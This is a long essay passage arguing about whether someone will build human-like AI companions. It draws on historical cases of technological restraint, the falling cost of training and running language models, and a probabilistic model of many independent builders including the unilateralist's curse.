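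The United States never banned nuclear power, but its regulators kept tightening the safety rules, sometimes while a plant was under construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s. Heninger calculates that under better rules the country could save $16 billion a year by switching a fifth of its electricity from coal to nuclear, and could avoid up to 20,000 deaths. Replacing natural gas instead, which by 2022 supplied twice as much American electricity as coal, would directly save almost nothing. Far more Americans approve of nuclear energy than did a decade or two ago, according to an opinion piece in Common Dreams (2026) that opposes the new small reactors.

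The third case is the vaccine challenge trial, in which researchers vaccinate volunteers and then deliberately infect them. A conventional trial has to wait for people to catch the disease, which takes many months at best, while a challenge trial takes about two months. During the Covid-19 pandemic, 38,000 people in 166 countries volunteered, but researchers ran only one challenge trial, and only after regulators had approved several vaccines. AI Impacts estimates that getting vaccines two months sooner would have saved $0.8–1.8 trillion and 90,000–110,000 lives in the United States alone. A second AI Impacts estimate, which compares monthly deaths before and after vaccination, gives only 20,000 lives. Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* reports a study estimating that challenge trials would have brought vaccines forward by one to eight months.

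Ethics boards held these trials back. In the US, these boards review any proposed medical research on people. Their members have little reason to take risks, because the board gets the blame if a trial goes wrong and the researchers get the credit if it goes well.

AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* raises as the biggest reason for doubt that people may not have been really tempted in these cases. Most of the benefit, such as cleaner air or an earlier end to the pandemic, would have gone to the public, and a power company or vaccine maker could have kept only a small part of it. But a person who builds a companion to talk to enjoys most of the benefit and needs nobody else to adopt it. People who resisted building technologies that would mostly have helped strangers might therefore still build one for themselves.

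### Cloning and gene-edited babies

Human reproductive technology is a closer comparison, because the people who want it would be the ones to benefit from it. Grace lists human cloning and human genetic engineering. In 1996 researchers in Scotland cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell, and a human clone seemed an obvious next step. Three decades later, nobody has shown that they have made one. An attempt would require human eggs, a fertility clinic and a woman willing to carry a risky pregnancy, and many countries ban human cloning. Demand is also low, because nearly everyone who wants a child has an easier way to have one. It is hard to tell how much of the restraint comes from the law and how much from lack of interest.

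Gene editing is a better test, because some parents carry genes for serious disease and would like to avoid passing them on. By 2018 researchers had the main tools. CRISPR, a technique for cutting DNA at a chosen place, was in wide use, and fertility clinics routinely created embryos in a dish. The Stanford law professor Hank Greely explains in KTVU's *Bay Area scientist launches new company with sights on gene-edited babies* (2025) that editing an embryo requires IVF, and that doing it responsibly would also take a lot of prior research on embryos. A team with expertise in CRISPR and IVF could have tried it in many countries. Nearly all such teams held back, but the risks were still unknown, which gave careful scientists good reason to wait.

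The Chinese scientist He Jiankui went ahead and created the first gene-edited babies in secret. He confirmed reports of them in November 2018 at a conference in Hong Kong. According to Mullin's *Baby Maker* (2026), three girls were born from the experiment, with genetic changes that were meant to protect them against HIV and that they could pass on to their own children. Scientists condemned the experiment. Distillations' *The CRISPR Babies* (2025) recounts that they asked what medical need could justify the edits and whether the science was ready.

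A Chinese court sent He Jiankui to prison for three years for what Fortune (2023) calls practising medicine without a licence. China then banned genome editing for reproduction. After leaving prison in 2022, he set up a laboratory in Beijing and announced work on a gene therapy for a muscle-wasting disease, but according to WIRED's *Baby Maker* he has published no results from it. He has also begun to talk about editing embryos again, this time to prevent Alzheimer's disease. It is unclear where he could do this, since almost every country, including the United States, prohibits editing that children would inherit.

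For several years, He Jiankui's punishment seemed to have ended attempts to create gene-edited children. Michigan Public (2025) reported in August that mainstream scientific organisations still considered any further attempts strictly off limits, but that Silicon Valley investors had become interested. Undark (2026) names Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive as startups with ambitions in embryo editing. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after its two founders fell out. WIRED's *Designer Baby Companies Are in Turmoil* quotes one of them, Eriona Hysolli, as saying that the dispute concerned a separate Cayman Islands entity of the same name. The other, Cathy Tie, immediately founded a new company, Origin Genomics, and promised to work only in the United States and under an ethics board.

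Academic researchers are also working on embryo editing. In June 2026 a team led by Dieter Egli at Columbia University reported editing human embryos at the single-cell stage with a gentler method than CRISPR's usual cuts. The team did not start any pregnancies and said it was not developing a treatment. The genome-editing researcher Alexis Komor nevertheless suggests in *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* (Tangermann, 2026) that the team may have broken a "gentleman's agreement" among scientists. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) reports that Origin Genomics was testing its own method on cells in September 2026.

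Gene-edited babies have remained extremely rare, with three known cases in eight years, but a prediction in 2017 that nobody would make one would have been wrong within about a year. Restraint stopped almost everyone, yet one scientist was enough to make that prediction false. The argument that someone will build a human-like machine likewise requires only one developer to go ahead.

Grace instead takes the case as evidence against the view that competition forces every society to adopt whatever makes it stronger. A country that let its citizens engineer their children might gain an advantage over others, yet countries have barely pursued this, even without a treaty to stop them. The evidence is limited because the advantage would take a generation to appear.

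### Cost and the number of possible builders

The technologies differ greatly in how many parties could have built them. The table starts with those that only a few could have built and ends with one that almost anyone could make, though the placements are rough. The nuclear figure is based on a US government estimate of about $7,000 per kilowatt, applied to a one-gigawatt plant.

| Technology | What it takes | Who could do it | Has anyone done it? |
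|---|---|---|---|
| Stratospheric geoengineering | $1–10 billion a year | Large countries, perhaps a few oil companies | No |
| Nuclear weapons | A national programme | States | Yes, but most programmes ended early |
| Nuclear power | About $7 billion per plant | Licensed power companies | Yes, in many countries |
| Covid-19 challenge trial | Volunteers, a secure clinic and ethics approval | Drug companies and research institutions | Once, after the first vaccines |
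| Human cloning | A laboratory and a fertility clinic | Small specialist teams | No confirmed case |
| Gene-edited babies | A laboratory and a fertility clinic | Small specialist teams | Yes, three known children |
| Alcohol under US Prohibition | Cheap equipment and ordinary ingredients | Almost anyone | Yes, constantly |

Grace lists recreational drugs, whose development she thinks safety concerns have slowed. That is probably true of pharmaceutical companies, which need licences, but much less true of people who make drugs illegally. The best-known example is Prohibition, though alcohol is not on any of the three lists. From 1920 to 1933 the United States banned the manufacture and sale of alcoholic drinks, but people went on distilling them in homes and sheds. The police closed many stills but could not find them all. Americans drank less, at least at first, but they could still get alcohol.

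Among the technologies in the table, restraint has been most complete where few parties could act. High cost keeps the number of builders small enough for opponents to deal with them one by one. Protesters could surround the site of a planned reactor, and Germany could order every nuclear plant to close, because everyone knew where the plants were. But cost alone doesn't determine whether a technology gets built. The United States could easily afford geoengineering and hasn't deployed it, while France spent enormous sums on nuclear power because its government wanted it.

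Visibility seems to matter at least as much as money. Officials can spot a reactor years before it produces any power. He Jiankui needed far less money and could work in secret until the gene-edited girls were born. Governments can also keep their work secret. AI Impacts gives Soviet biological weapons research as the best example of a state secretly doing what most people considered unethical.

Licensed institutions were also involved in most of the successes. A vaccine maker that infected volunteers without permission would risk its standing with doctors and regulators, and perhaps its existence. Fertility doctors also risk their careers. Even the embryo-editing startups have to seek support from ethics boards and established scientists if they want patients.

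Norms can also restrain people when a technology is cheap and nobody needs a licence. Grace points out that many people find Victorian clothes more attractive than modern ones, and anybody could wear them on the street, but hardly anyone does because it would look odd. The norm keeps Victorian dress rare but doesn't come close to eliminating it, since people still wear it to costume parties every weekend.

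The seven cases in the table fit the idea that restraint holds mainly where building is expensive, visible or dependent on licensed institutions, but they are too few to establish it, and six come from collections of supposed successes. AI Impacts similarly expects the lessons of nuclear power to apply better if powerful AI requires large facilities and equipment that officials can track than if people can build it on a small scale from common materials. A companion program that runs on a home computer is clearly small-scale, but officials could easily find a large company that offers companions to millions of customers.

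### Delays and bad ideas

A determinist can accept nearly all of this history and reply that most of it concerns delay. Strep A vaccine trials resumed, and researchers eventually ran a Covid-19 challenge trial. Weavers got their shuttle, though five thousand years later than they could have. Bostrom's conjecture has no deadline, so even geoengineering, first proposed in 1974, is not a counterexample.

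In his own survey, Maas suggests that neural networks, the technology behind today's language models, may have arrived decades late because early funding and attention went to a rival approach based on symbols and rules. In the early 1990s DARPA, the US military's research agency, also ended a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think" and moved the money to more practical computing. Anyone who took those decisions as evidence that such machines would never exist would have been wrong.

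Delay still matters to a forecast with a date, and it can cause further delay. AI Impacts notes that nuclear power was getting cheaper with each doubling of capacity until around 1970, when regulation and opposition slowed construction and left engineers with fewer chances to learn how to build plants cheaply. Geoengineering stayed untested for a similar reason. This seems less likely to happen to human-like AI, since developers improve most of its parts for ordinary assistants anyway.

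Another objection is that many abandoned projects were poor ideas. Nuclear-powered aircraft were dangerous and expensive, and Teller's bomb had no obvious use. If people dropped a technology because it was useless, that is little evidence that they could resist one they wanted.

It can be hard to tell whether a technology was rejected or just wasn't good enough yet, as with electric cars. They were as common as petrol cars in the United States in the 1900s, and Maas attributes their decline to culture, because buyers came to see petrol cars as more masculine and better for touring. Gietelink Oldenziel, commenting on the essay, finds this deeply implausible and points to the batteries, which improved about fivefold in energy density between 1990 and 2020 alone. The two explanations overlap, since weak batteries limited the cars' range and made them worse for touring. But if the batteries were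 the main cause of the decline, electric cars belong with the products that weren't good enough yet.

Maas accepts that people abandoned some projects because they thought them unworkable, too expensive or redundant. He finds that political infighting or diplomatic haggling was decisive in others, and that real concern about risk, treaties or public opinion was decisive in a few. Only those few are examples of the kind of restraint that someone hoping to prevent human-like AI would need.

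### The missing records

Maas replies to the sceptics that the known cases are probably an undercount. People remember dangerous new weapons more readily than weapons that were proposed but never built, which may be recorded only in a footnote or not at all. Historians also tend to explain such cases away. When a government gives up a promising technology because of the risk, people later assume that it could never have worked, since otherwise the government would have raced to build it.

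He is surely right that the records are incomplete, but the gap doesn't favour only his side. Bad ideas that people sensibly dropped also leave few records, so finding more abandoned projects wouldn't necessarily raise the share that people gave up out of caution. Secret successes are missing too. The world knows about the gene-edited girls because the news got out and He Jiankui wanted to present the work at a conference. A hobbyist who builds an artificial companion at home and tells nobody would not appear in any survey.

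In the Verfassungsblog essay, Maas is cautious about applying any of this to AI. Holding back seems to have been easier for a single country or organisation when development was long and uncertain with nothing profitable to sell along the way, when one institution controlled the work, or when the public disliked the technology. He thinks all three conditions are weaker or absent in AI, and that AI also lacks many of the features that made joint bans on weapons possible.

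Human-like AI certainly lacks two of the obstacles that stopped earlier technologies. The first is that some technologies are useless until they are finished. A nuclear-powered aircraft has no use until it flies, whereas a slightly better memory already makes a chatbot a slightly better companion. The second is that a single body can sometimes end a project. A Soviet committee ended OGAS, a planned national computer network, by cancelling it, because nobody else in the country could build one, but no committee controls the open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

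Public dislike is the most plausible of the three, since many people find artificial companions unsettling. It could deter companies from building them, as it deterred most scientists from editing babies' genes. But someone building one in private would have less to fear from public dislike than He Jiankui did, because the work requires no clinic, patients or medical licence.

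## How falling costs increase the number of possible builders

Building a companion at home takes no clinic or licence, but it does take money. The argument's second premise is that many people are becoming able to afford it. Before language models, people who argued this way looked mainly at the price of hardware. Grace (2015) calculated for AI Impacts that a computer as powerful as a human brain would cost between $3 an hour and $1 trillion an hour, depending on the estimate of the brain's computing power. She expected someone to build a human-level AI by the time the hardware cost about $1 million, because a machine that could replace a $50-an-hour worker for three years would be worth roughly that much. The roboticist Hans Moravec thought it wouldn't make economic sense until the hardware cost about $1,000. People on internet forums argued that cheaper computing would make it easier for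 even a small group to build an AI.

Grace and Moravec both asked when a machine would earn back the price of its hardware. A hobbyist in 2026 doesn't have to buy the hardware or earn anything back. Suleyman thinks a laptop and some cloud credits are enough, because the builder can "vibe-code" most of the features by describing them and letting an AI write the program. He is right about most of the costs, but he leaves out the largest, training the underlying AI model, which somebody else has already paid for.

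### What each part costs

| Part of the system | Rough cost in 2026 | Who can pay |
|---|---|---|
| Training a base model | $12 million for one run of a good open-weight model, and far more for the leading ones | AI companies, governments, a few very rich people |
| Fine-tuning a small model | $15 | Most hobbyists |
| Running it for one person | $12 to $125 a month | Most hobbyists |
| Character, memory and tools | Little except time | Anyone who can write clear instructions |

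Training the base model, the general language model underneath a chatbot, is the only very expensive part of building one. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give training costs of at least $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly up to $100 million for GPT-4. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, though that presumably includes the cost of serving customers.

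A good open-weight model costs much less to train. The Chinese company Moonshot released one, Kimi K2.5, in January 2026. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that training it took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations. If a rented chip costs $3 an hour and performs 400 trillion calculations a second, that training takes about 4 million chip-hours and costs about $12 million, excluding staff, data and failed experiments.

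Individuals can train only much weaker models from scratch. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy runs nanochat, a project that lets one person train a small chatbot on rented chips. Willison explains in *nanochat* that about $100 rents a machine with eight chips for four hours, which is enough to train a model that can hold an almost coherent conversation. In 2019, OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2, using 32 chips for a week. In January, Willison (2026) reproduced a note that describes matching GPT-2 in three hours for about $73. The cost therefore fell 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. A week later, the leaderboard in *nanochat* showed that the time had fallen to 2.76 hours.

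However, GPT-2 could not pass for a person. If the cost of training a model like Kimi K2.5 also fell 2.5-fold a year, it would take about ten years to drop from $12 million to $1,000. Until then, hobbyists who want a convincing companion would need a model someone else has trained.

Fine-tuning such a model is cheap if the model is small. The machine that Karpathy recommends costs $24 an hour, or $3 for each of its eight chips. A builder who adjusts only a small share of a small model's parameters can adapt it to one person's messages in a few hours on a single chip. At that rate, five hours would cost $15. The largest models need many chips at once and cost far more to fine-tune.

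The rest of the work is mostly writing. The persona is a page or two of instructions. A simple memory can be a file of past conversations, with a short program that finds the relevant ones and adds them to the prompt. Tools such as a calendar or web search need ordinary code, which an AI can write. Keeping a character consistent for months may still take many evenings of adjustment, and API prices don't include that work.

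### One companion for a month

Suppose someone sends an AI companion 100 messages a day. For each reply, the program sends the model 4,000 tokens (short pieces of text averaging about three-quarters of an English word) containing the persona, some memories and the recent conversation. The model writes back 150 tokens. Over 30 days, the model reads 12 million tokens and writes 450,000.

Moonshot's newer model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, costs $2 per million tokens in and $10 per million out (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). A month of conversations that uses 12 million tokens in and 450,000 out therefore costs $28.50, or about a cent per reply. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 costs twice as much. GPT-4 once cost $30 per million tokens in and $60 per million out, according to *Higher Performance, Lower Prices*, so the same conversations would have cost $387.

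The cost of the home version is based on a hypothetical $4,000 computer that lasts three years and uses 60 kilowatt-hours of electricity a month at 20 cents each. More than half of the computer's price is for the graphics card, a top gaming model that cost just under $2,500 in August 2025.

| Way of running the companion | Monthly cost |
|---|---|
| API, Kimi K3.1 Pro | $28.50 |
| API, Claude Opus 5.5 | $57 |
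| API, GPT-4 at its old price | $387 |
| Home, new computer | $123 |
| Home, computer already owned | $12 |

The API bill depends most on how much memory the program sends with each message. Sending 20,000 tokens of background instead of 4,000 would raise the Kimi bill to about $125 a month. Providers also charge for the reasoning some models do before they answer, and 500 extra tokens per reply would add $15. But providers usually discount text that a program sends repeatedly, such as the persona. Many people in rich countries could afford any of these bills, though $125 a month is a lot to spend on a hobby.

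A new computer costs more than the API and runs a weaker model, but it gives the builder privacy and a companion that no company can withdraw.

The home computer couldn't run Kimi K3.1 Pro. Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that the model has 3 trillion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte each, they take up 1.5 terabytes, so storing them would take 47 gaming cards with 32 gigabytes each. Renting three of the eight-chip machines to run a private copy would cost $72 an hour in total, or about $52,000 for a month of continuous use. The API is cheap because many customers share the same machines. Shiller gives the example of one model on one cluster of chips carrying on the conversations of a hundred virtual friends.

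### The price of a fixed level of performance

These prices are falling quickly. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) measured the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks covering maths, science and games of skill. Since 2023 that price has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) calculate that a $50,000 car whose price fell as fast would cost $296 after two years. They find that the fall is four times as fast as that of DNA sequencing and six times as fast as that of computing.

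In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a PhD-level multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology for about $0.30 per question. By mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Luna scored about the same for $0.0004 per question. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) puts the drop in cost at roughly 725-fold.

How fast prices fall depends heavily on the test. Epoch AI earlier estimated that they fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, and that the price of matching GPT-4 on science questions fell 40-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a study by Erol and colleagues that found falls of 24.5-fold a year on one set of maths problems and only 3.23-fold on another. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) found that the price per token fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, or a little under threefold a year. This rate is lower partly because the price per token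 doesn't reflect that newer models' tokens are more useful. Prices fell faster for cheap models than for flagships, which favours hobbyists.

None of these benchmarks measures whether a machine seems like a person, and Zhang and colleagues found little connection between benchmark scores and seeming human, so the benchmarks don't show that convincing companions get 13 times cheaper each year. But companions run on tokens, and token prices have clearly fallen. In the worked example, the bill fell from $387 to $28.50 while the model got much better.

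### More builders, or better models

Pilz and colleagues describe what happens as computing gets cheaper. In their model, a developer's spending on training, *i*, determines how well the resulting AI performs, *p*:

*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

The hardware function *f*ₕ turns dollars into calculations, and the algorithm function *f*ₐ turns calculations into performance. Chips and algorithms both improve, so the same amount of money buys more performance every year.

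Falling costs have two effects, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect and the performance effect. The access effect is that more people can reach a given level of performance. Training a program to recognise images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that the same budget buys a better model, so the richest developers move on to things that nobody could do before. In Pilz and colleagues' illustration, a large company is the first to reach an imaginary "Capability X", followed by a smaller company with a moderate budget and then an individual. By the time the individual reaches it, the large company is far ahead again.

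Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with little more than a quarter of the computation that OpenAI had used for GPT-4 three years earlier. Yet Kimi K2.5 scores 148 on Epoch's capability index, compared with 126 for the original GPT-4. By the time Kimi K2.5 came out, OpenAI had released GPT-5.2, which scores 154.

The performance effect matters more for some purposes, such as trading, where a firm gains little from last year's best model if its rivals have this year's. But an AI companion only has to seem like a person to its users, and this requirement stays roughly the same because people don't become much harder to convince from year to year. Once costs fall enough for an individual to afford to build such a companion, further progress by the leading companies can't make it unaffordable again.

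Pilz and colleagues describe performance ceilings, where the leaders can hardly improve and everyone else catches up. For example, programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s. Human-likeness in conversation may have such a ceiling too. In Turing tests, interrogators already pick GPT-4.5 as the human more often than they pick the real person, so a better model has little left to gain on that test.

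The threshold isn't completely fixed, though. ELIZA impressed people in the 1960s but fooled few of Jones and Bergen's interrogators. ELIZA's first users weren't testing whether it was human, but experience has probably also made people harder to impress. If commercial companions become much more lifelike, today's may come to seem as mechanical as ELIZA does now. However, people's standards took decades to change after ELIZA, and a hobbyist can replace a companion's model with a newer one while keeping its persona and memories.

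Costs could also rise. Demand for AI chips exceeds supply, and a company can raise its API prices or withdraw a model. This would hardly affect a hobbyist who has already downloaded a model and owns the computer to run it. Pilz and colleagues call the release of a model's parameters irreversible for this reason.

The access effect is therefore the main support for the claim that at least one human-like machine will exist. The performance effect matters more for how common such machines will be and who will make them. Pilz and colleagues expect the leaders to keep an advantage wherever developers compete for limited attention, as in entertainment. Most people might prefer a company's better companion to a hobbyist's, but the hobbyist could still build one.

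### How far behind free and home-run models are

In their basic model, Pilz and colleagues assume that people use only the AI models they train themselves. They then drop this assumption, because people can also use models through APIs or download open-weight ones. What a hobbyist can build therefore depends on how far the downloadable models lag behind the best ones.

The best open-weight models are months behind the best public models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models on 3 December 2026, using an index that combines several benchmarks. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. The comparison covers only public models, and companies may have reached the same scores sooner with private ones.

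Epoch AI found that open-weight models trailed the leading models by an average of four months on its own index in the first part of 2026. Its *Open-weight models* lists a longer lag for some abilities, with six to seven months in hacking skills and about seven in understanding photographs of furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance, and four to six months on public ones. Some open-weight models are evidently better at well-known tests than at unfamiliar tasks, so the true gap is probably closer to the larger figures.

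Models that fit on a home computer lag further. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models running on a single gaming card could match the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier, but warned that the real lag might be somewhat longer because developers often tune small models for particular benchmarks. Osman (2026) was less optimistic in *The Desktop Frontier*, predicting that a model running on one such card would match GLM 5.2, a large open-weight model, in roughly 18 months. If he is right, models that run on home computers are more than a year and a half behind the best.

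For a companion, even a lag of two years may not matter much. LLaMa-3.1-405B, released in July 2024, passed for human in more than half of its games when given a persona. It is too large for one gaming card, but it could fit on one eight-chip machine. Renting that machine for two hours every evening would cost $1,440 a month, which a determined enthusiast could afford but most people couldn't.

It is less certain that a model that fits on one card could do as well. The best evidence comes from LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better one. In Epoch AI's data, Google's small Gemma 3, from March 2025, has a higher LMArena rating than the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. So models run at home are good at conversation by the standards of about a year earlier, though a good answer is not always a human-like one. By November 2026, Willison had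 written about running a 27-billion-parameter model on a laptop, so part of Suleyman's claim may soon be true without the cloud credits.

### Robot bodies

Giving an AI system a body is a separate expense. Anyone can copy software for almost nothing, but each robot needs its own motors, battery and frame. Roodman and Bye find that the price of AI has fallen 18 times as fast as the price of lithium batteries, which most mobile robots need.

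Companies are no longer the only ones who can build small humanoids. In 2025 engineers at UC Berkeley published the design of Berkeley Humanoid Lite, a robot about 80 centimetres tall with 3D-printed parts, which costs under $5,000 to build. ToddlerBot, an open-source humanoid from Stanford, is smaller and costs under $6,000. Besides paying for either robot, the builder has to assemble it, maintain it and connect it to a language model.

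Neither comes close to Schwitzgebel's mall robot, which has an expressive face and can plead on its knees. A hobbyist could probably give a small robot a voice, a memory and a personality now, because those are software. Making it move among strangers all day without falling over is much harder. Shiller expects robots to be only a small part of the digital minds in his projections, and most of the rest to run on servers. Since a human-like machine doesn't need a body, expensive robots do little to weaken the claim that one will exist, but they probably mean that the first ones a hobbyist can afford will exist only on a screen.

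### Model makers and character makers

One could object that hobbyists don't build human-like machines. They write some text and attach it to a model that a company has spent millions or billions of dollars on, so counting them as builders seems misleading.

The objection is right that hobbyists depend on companies. A persona prompt is useless without a capable model, and even the best prompt would not make GPT-2 a convincing friend. This dependence also weakens the argument that human-like machines will appear whether or not they are profitable. The characters may appear regardless of profit, but most of the money for the models came from companies that expected to profit from them. If nobody had expected AI to be profitable, hobbyists would have far less to use.

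But builders depend mostly on money that companies have already spent. If every AI company closed, the models that people have downloaded would still work. Builders who rely on an API are more vulnerable, since the company could shut it off or train the next model to refuse the role.

Hobbyists also contribute more than the objection implies. GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test only when given a written persona. A model's memory and apparent goals likewise depend on what someone builds around it.

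Human-like AI can therefore have two kinds of builder. A model maker trains the base model, which costs at least millions of dollars, so model makers are few and easy to find. A character maker decides who the machine will seem to be and can do this for the price of a phone contract. The two can be separate, or one company can do both jobs, as when an AI developer gives its own assistant a personality.

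Separating them also makes the argument's second and third premises easier to satisfy. Few people who wanted an artificial companion could have paid to train a model, but now a model maker supplies most of what they need, even if it has no interest in making companions itself. Even if Moonshot had trained Kimi K3.1 Pro only to write software, someone who has never written a program could still use it to make an artificial companion. Pilz and colleagues expect individuals and small groups to try a wider range of uses than companies do, because their interests are broader. The chance that at least one of them will make a human-like machine depends on how many have both the desire and the means to do so.

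## From many possible builders to at least one willing builder

When many people could build a human-like machine, somebody may be almost certain to do it even if each of them is very unlikely to. Let *N* be the number of parties with the means, where a party is a person or an organisation. Let *p* be the chance that any one of them builds such a machine within some period, such as ten years. Each party then has a chance of 1 − *p* of not building one. If the parties decide independently, the chance that none of them builds one is 1 − *p* multiplied by itself *N* times. The chance that at least one does is therefore:

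P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of the parties want such a machine, a tenth of those start work, and half of those succeed. Then *p* is 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.001. The chance of at least one machine is about 2% with 20 parties, about 63% with 1,000, and over 99.9% with 10,000.

The average number of builders is *N* × *p*, though the actual number varies. With 1,000 parties the average is one, but there is a 37% chance of no builder, a 37% chance of exactly one and a 26% chance of more. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton found that this pattern, called a Poisson distribution, accounts for almost all the variation in how many people independently made each invention on lists compiled by Merton and by Ogburn and Thomas. According to Simonton's *Select Publication Abstracts*, the fit implies that a large proportion of possible inventions never appear.

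Falling costs raise *N*, since millions of people can now afford to run a companion on a model that few organisations could pay to train. Armstrong's *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016) applies the same reasoning to geoengineering. He argues that if most cities could afford it, someone would almost certainly start, even if most of the world thought it a terrible idea. (AI Impacts' cost estimate implies that most cities could not afford it.) But he thinks a city would be very unlikely to go ahead over the world's objections in practice, because countries have institutions for negotiating such things. He expects the problem to be worst with new or poorly regulated technologies.

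### When one obstacle stops everyone

Armstrong's doubt about cities is really a doubt about independence. Builders live under the same laws and norms, and many depend on the same few suppliers of models. Suppose there is a probability *q* that one of these stops everyone. The formula becomes:

P(at least one) = (1 − *q*) × [1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ]

The part in square brackets can't exceed 1, so the result can't exceed 1 − *q*, however many parties there are. If *q* is 0.3, the ceiling is 70%. A *q* of 0.3 could come from several smaller risks, such as a law, a norm and a supplier's decision that each had an independent 11% chance of stopping everyone (1 − 0.89³ ≈ 0.3).

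A norm has held back a whole field before. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe how a large group of American microbiologists agreed in mid-1974 to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different sources. But the moratorium lasted only until February 1975, when a conference at Asilomar produced safety guidelines, and those involved were professional scientists who could negotiate with one another.

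An obstacle that stops only some of the builders is much weaker than one that stops them all. A refusal by every API supplier, for example, would not stop people who run their own models. The table compares an obstacle that stops everyone with one that stops nine parties in ten, with *p* still at 0.001.

| Parties with the means | Chance of at least one builder, no shared obstacle | 30% risk of an obstacle that stops everyone | 30% risk of an obstacle that stops nine in ten |
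|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 44% | 47% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 70% | 89% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9% | 70% | over 99.9% |

With a million parties, the obstacle that stops only nine in ten makes practically no difference. The 70% ceiling applies only if the obstacle stops everyone. A law or company policy is unlikely to do that, but a technical obstacle could. For example, if existing methods can't keep a character consistent for years, they will fail for every builder.

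Uncertainty about *p* also matters, because whatever makes it low for one party probably makes it low for the others. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) shows this effect with a simplified calculation of whether the galaxy contains other civilisations. It multiplies nine factors to get the chance that one arises at a given star. If each factor is exactly 0.1, that chance is one in a billion, and with 100 billion stars an empty galaxy is practically impossible (3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴). If each factor could instead lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2, its average is still 0.1, but the chance of an empty galaxy rises to 21%.

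Suppose *p*, the chance that any one party builds the machine, is equally likely to be 0.002 or one in a million, so that it averages about 0.001. With 10,000 parties, somebody almost certainly builds the machine if *p* is 0.002, but the chance is only 1% if *p* is one in a million. The overall chance is therefore about 50%, whereas using the average value of *p* would give more than 99.9%. Anyone who is unsure of *p* should be much less confident that somebody will build the machine than a calculation from the average implies.

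### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg use the simple formula to explain what they call the unilateralist's curse. They imagine a group in which every member wants what is best for everyone, and any member can take a step that affects everyone. Each member estimates the value of the step and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. Estimates contain errors, so even when the step is harmful, the most optimistic member may overrate it enough to act, in effect deciding for the whole group.

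In their model, each estimate is the true value plus a random error from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, each member has a 16% chance of wrongly judging it positive. The chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50% with four members and 97% with 20, the number of nations in their geoengineering example.

One historical example is Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner who imported a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done so. Austin reportedly said that a few rabbits would do little harm and might provide "a touch of home" and some hunting. The rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

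The curse fits some possible builders of human-like AI. An engineer might release a companion to relieve loneliness and be wrong about its effects. But a widower who builds a copy of his wife for himself isn't estimating the common good, and he may be right about what he wants. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) acknowledge in a footnote to an earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* that self-interested people can also make the wrong decision for everyone, either because their interests conflict with the common good or because they overestimate their own gains. The formula works for such people too, but *p* then measures how many want the thing, not only how many misjudge it.

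The difference affects what could restrain them. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people share information, allow for the fact that others have held back, or defer to a law or a vote. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* analyses the second of these. A rational altruist realises that her choice matters only if nobody else acts, and that the others may have held back because they saw a problem she missed. Suppose 15 people each have an impression that is right three times in four. If they all acted on their impressions, at least one would go ahead with a harmful project 99% of the time. Rational altruists would act on a favourable impression only about 15% of the time, which would cut the risk to about 43%, and adding more people would not push it towards certainty.

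Seeing that others have chosen not to build a system doesn't restrain someone who wants different things than they do. If a widower wants an AI copy of his wife and nobody else has built one, he learns only that nobody else wanted one. Information from others wouldn't change his mind either, unless it concerned the copy's effect on him. He might still obey a law against it.

### Unusual motives and worthless machines

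People's motives vary far more than those in the model. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom imagines that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Very few people want to destroy a city, but he expects that in a large population some would do it out of hatred, revenge, delusion or curiosity. However immoral or self-defeating an action is, he thinks "some residual fraction of humans" would choose it, especially if the idea is well known. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city and could not be deterred by punishment, which amounts to more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion.

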